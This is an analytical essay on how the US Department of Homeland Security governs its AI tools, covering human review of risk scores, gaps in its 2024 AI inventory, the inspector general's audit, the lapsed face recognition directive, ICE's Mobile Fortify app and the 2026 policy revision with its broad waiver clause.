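The Brennan Center researchers wrote that people's tendency to defer to automated outputs is well documented. Recent research on courts is more mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override risk scores, and saw no sign of over-reliance in the available evidence. In the first randomized trial of a risk score in real court decisions, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those in cases without the score. The trial is narrow evidence, since an early analysis of it covered only one judge.

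People who override an algorithm's score do not always make a better decision. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some judges outperformed an algorithm, apparently because they were better at identifying relevant facts, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse and were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though an out-of-state address is a poor guide to whether someone will misbehave before trial. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a more worrying result from Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

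The best support for Hysen's view comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial with social workers who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in foster care. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the workers did not investigate more families overall. The workers did not simply follow the score. It seems to have helped them focus on what had changed in a family, and Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

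This is strong evidence that human review can work, but the conditions were favorable. The social workers discussed each case in teams of about five. They knew what information went into the score, and they had facts that the algorithm lacked. ICE officers may also have information about a case that the Hurricane Score did not include, but DHS did not describe any group discussion, and it claimed that one benefit of the score was speed across thousands of cases. A judge usually also hears from a defense lawyer, which Belsher said was not possible in ICE's first custody decision.

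DHS could measure how well its reviewers do. In December 2024, thirteen members of the House asked the department how often immigration agents' decisions differ from an AI tool's assessment. If agents almost never disagree with a tool, their review is probably a formality. If they often disagree, DHS could use the outcomes to check whether the agents or the tool were right more often. This would be easier for people under supervision than for people in detention, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have fled.

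## Do disclosure and internal rules restrain the department?

Outsiders can ask such questions only about tools they know exist. Hysen's main evidence that DHS was open about its AI was the inventory the department published in December 2024.

### The 2024 inventory

The inventory had 54 data fields for each of its 158 active uses, up from 17 the year before. Hysen wrote that earlier versions had included ideas nobody carried out and technologies that were not AI. The new one separated real uses from proposals. DHS also reviewed sensitive uses it had kept off earlier lists, and decided it could publish at least some information about every use M-24-10 covered.

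Hysen found that 24 of the 29 deployed AI uses affecting rights or safety met the required safeguards, including 14 that involved recognizing or photographing faces. The other five had extensions.

The list left out AI in the department's intelligence offices and in national security systems, because a separate White House memorandum of October 2024 governed those. It also left out some ordinary commercial products, such as spam filters. The omission of the intelligence offices matters to Americans as well as foreigners. Just Security pointed out that DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis has a domestic focus and has developed AI tools that it may be using to analyze Americans' social media posts.

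Hysen wrote that DHS would release information in April 2025 on how it would meet the memorandum's requirements. He also committed DHS to meeting civil society groups about AI at least once a quarter. These meetings let critics question officials directly but give them no power to stop a tool. He made both promises five weeks before the change of administration, so his successors would be responsible for keeping them.

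### Missing explanations

M-24-10 required DHS to describe the main risks of each rights- or safety-impacting use and how it managed them. Just Security found the same paragraph in the entry for every such CBP tool without an extension, about a third of the department's deployed total. According to it, CBP had tested the system and dealt with its risks, but the details "may be law enforcement sensitive".

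Some secrecy is justified, but using the same paragraph for every tool suggests that CBP did not ask which details were sensitive. One of the tools was CBP One, a phone app for asylum seekers at the border that critics said failed to recognize darker-skinned migrants. DHS had published extensive details of the app's AI in a privacy assessment several months earlier, so it is hard to see why the inventory could not describe the risks.

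USCIS and ICE disclosed more, but not always in a useful form. USCIS listed several risks for ARGOS, a system that helps analysts look for fraud by companies using E-Verify, the government's online check of whether a person may legally work. One risk was that the software might miss sarcasm or irony. The agency wrote that "bias monitoring" was in place but didn't specify which biases it monitored or how much bias it would tolerate, so readers can't tell whether it has fixed the problems it listed.

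Just Security also wanted reasons for the five extensions. For two of them the inventory noted that required documents were missing, and for the others it gave no explanation. The five tools were:

- CBP Translate, which officers use for informal conversations
- Babel and Fivecast ONYX, which search social media and other public sources for information on people CBP is already interested in
- a CBP body scanner that looks for concealed objects on pedestrians, and can lead to a pat-down
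- an HSI tool that picks out faces in video evidence, so that investigators can compare them with federal databases

In his post, Hysen gave one reason for all five: DHS needed more information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. That explains the delay, but it also means DHS was using the tools without knowing enough about how well they worked. He did not explain why the department had to keep using them in the meantime. CBP planned to drop Fivecast ONYX in 2025 for budget reasons, so it is hard to argue that the agency could not have paused it.

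Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis*, reported that DHS had left some fields blank and had entered contract numbers that matched no purchase order, so readers could not always tell which company had made a tool. Shah also found that the label "retired" was ambiguous because DHS applied it both to tools it had stopped using and to tools it had taken off the list because it decided they were not AI.

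Shah also wrote that DHS went against the Biden administration's requirements by continuing to approve tools that it had found to be rights-impacting and potentially biased or mistaken. This complaint is weaker, because M-24-10 required safeguards for such tools but did not ban them.

By the end of 2024, according to Shah, the department had shut down Asylum Text Analytics, the fraud-detection tool that immigrant rights groups had criticized that summer. It had also shut down a model that predicted the approval of one type of immigration application. Shah credits pressure from civil rights groups, though M-24-10's December deadline may also have contributed. The closures suggest that public criticism and binding deadlines could change what the department did.

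### The inspector general's audit

The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published an audit of AI governance soon after Hysen left. The auditors praised several steps from his time in office, including appointing a chief AI officer and reviewing AI uses, but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). DHS agreed with the auditors' recommendations.

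Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* quotes the auditors' most serious finding about the inventory, that DHS had "limited evidence" to show why it considered its uses of AI consistent with federal requirements. The department and its agencies also had no formal process for validating the information they reported. GAO, the audit office of Congress, had separately recommended that DHS verify its inventory's accuracy, and DHS had agreed to that as well.

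Hysen said several offices reviewed each use during 2024. But officials can review an entry without a reliable way to confirm its facts, so his figure of 24 compliant uses deserves some caution.

The auditors also found that the privacy and civil rights offices lacked the resources to monitor AI properly. The privacy office had no formal process to make sure its compliance reviews were finished, and an internal check in 2024 found several incomplete, including some on generative AI. The civil rights office had drafted but not finalized a framework for assessing AI's risks. Seldon reported in *DHS Advances AI Governance but Gaps in Oversight and Compliance Remain* that DHS also lacked a full plan for carrying out its AI strategy.

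Hysen had promised to involve these two offices "from day one". Involving them early does little to protect people if the offices lack the staff to check a tool once officers are using it.

### The face recognition directive

Face recognition is a good test of whether the department's rules last, because DHS had written detailed ones of its own before M-24-10 existed. Hysen wrote that the requirements of Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023, largely exceeded M-24-10's. He described its main terms as follows:

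- DHS must rigorously test face recognition to national and international standards, and approve every use through a department-wide review.
- US citizens may opt out of specific uses outside law enforcement.
- DHS may not use face recognition as the sole basis for any law enforcement or civil enforcement action.

The directive also required human examiners to review possible matches before anyone acted on them, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. It prohibited using the technology for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring", as quoted by HSToday.

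The directive had some practical effect. In January 2025 DHS published a report, required by the directive, that reviewed the performance of eight priority uses of face recognition and face capture. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* reported that the reviewers used direct testing and operational statistics, and compared results between demographic groups where possible. The DHS report was much more informative than the paragraph CBP had repeated in the inventory a month earlier.

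The directive was still on the DHS website on 14 February 2025 but disappeared shortly afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. Later that year, staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that DHS could not confirm whether the directive was still official policy. They recommended that DHS restore and publicly affirm it, or issue a similar one.

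Illinois and Chicago, which sued DHS in January 2026, allege that it rescinded the directive on or before 14 February 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) lists the case as ongoing. A second federal *Complaint* (2026), filed in July over the surveillance of protesters and legal observers, also states that the government rescinded the directive.

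The directive has probably lapsed. Neither lawsuit proves this, but DHS could easily have told the oversight board that the directive still applied, and it did not. Even if the directive is still in force, officers are unlikely to feel bound by a rule that their own department cannot confirm.

### Mobile Fortify

In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that ICE was using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people during immigration enforcement away from the border. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app checks the picture against a CBP system for verifying travelers. If it finds no match, the officer can scan the person's fingerprints with the phone and search the government's largest biometric database. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarizes the internal DHS privacy document that describes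 these steps.

According to the same document, ICE gives people no chance to decline a scan. This does not violate Directive 026-11, because the directive's opt-out never covered law enforcement. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reported that DHS keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

The ban on acting on a match alone is more relevant. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (November 2025), from a coalition of civil liberties groups, objected that ICE agents "apparently" could treat a match as definitive proof of someone's immigration status, even when other evidence contradicted it. If agents detain people on that basis, as the letter suggests they might, they are doing what the directive prohibited. The ban did not cover agents who treat a match as a lead and then question the person and look at documents.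 But an agent who acts on a result during a street stop has probably skipped the examiner's review that the directive required.

The department says agents do not know a person's citizenship when they first meet them, and use the app to identify the person. According to Raw Story's *DHS says people can't refuse scanning by ICE's facial recognition app*, the privacy document also stated that ICE takes no action when the app finds no match, unless officers discover other violations. Asked about the app, DHS said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", so outsiders cannot tell how agents treat a match.

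A correct match can help the person an officer has stopped. The Illinois lawsuit describes a 16-year-old near a high school who told agents that he was a citizen but did not have his school ID with him. One agent asked another, "Can you do facial?", and the other pointed a phone at the boy. A reliable app might quickly clear a citizen in that position, but after a wrong match, agents who trusted the app over the boy's own account would have little reason to keep checking.

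The lawsuit alleges that DHS has used the app more than 100,000 times. DHS has not published performance figures for it. If the app matched one person in a thousand to the wrong record, 100,000 uses would produce about 100 wrong matches.

The technology is also spreading beyond DHS. Until December 2025, CBP offered a similar app, Mobile Identify, to local police who help with immigration enforcement. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ICE planned to give a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand agencies. ICE's privacy office decided that existing paperwork was enough to cover the new app for three years, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. Lawmakers investigating Mobile Fortify say it needs its own privacy assessment.

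The *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* describes a bill that Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee have proposed, which would restrict the apps to ports of entry and stop DHS from sharing them with other police forces. A future secretary could not cancel a statute the way DHS appears to have canceled Directive 026-11.

### The rules in late 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and in April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, a memo on accelerating federal use of AI. Agencies must still publish an inventory because Trump's own 2020 order and statutes require it. The inventory still has some value, since FedScoop's reporters learned of the downgraded visa fraud tool from the 2026 update, but publishing it did not restore the tool's safeguards.

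The department's internal oversight seems to have weakened. Shah wrote in April 2025 that DHS had "gutted its civil rights office". Shah is a committed opponent of the department's enforcement work, but the inspector general had already found that the office lacked the resources to monitor AI, so even modest cuts would have further limited its ability to do so.

DHS also revised its main AI policy, Directive 139-08, which dated from 16 January 2025, four days before Biden left office. The new version took effect in September 2026, and DHS released it quietly in October. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, found that much of the content was the same. DHS removed or edited language on equity and underserved communities, in line with the administration's priorities. The chief privacy officer no longer has to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections,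 only that it "complies" with them. This gives the officer less support for objecting to a lawful system that leaves people with less privacy in practice.

The revised policy also directs DHS to share its models and code across the government and to release AI code as open source. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Wilkinson that publishing code could make the department more transparent. But Bowman warned that one DHS agency might use another's model for a new purpose that the original privacy review had never considered.

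DHS kept its ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance or for improper predictions of emotional state or future behavior. That same September, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud before they happen. DHS had been working on the system with another contractor since at least 2020, so the project began before Hysen took office and continued after he left.

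An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency's technology office "will assess" any AI in the contract for consistency with the directive. The assessment would come after the award, whereas Hysen had wanted privacy and civil rights considered at every stage.

The most disputed change lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans. Bowman objected that the officer can do this indefinitely, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without telling Congress or the public. Bowman argued that requirements the department can waive this way are not really rules. Wilkinson reported no explanation from DHS for the clause.

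One argument for the new waivers is that rigid rules sometimes work badly in an emergency. M-24-10 also allowed waivers, but only from the minimum practices, and the officer had to justify and recertify them. The new waivers must be consistent with "law, regulation, and government-wide policy", so the officer cannot use them to avoid White House rules. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubted that this would limit the officer much, since a capable officer could write a justification that explained away any conflict.

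The restriction also does not protect rules that DHS added on its own, such as the surveillance ban. That ban covers only "improper" surveillance, so officials need no waiver for a program they consider proper. The waiver clause matters most for programs they would otherwise have to reject as improper.
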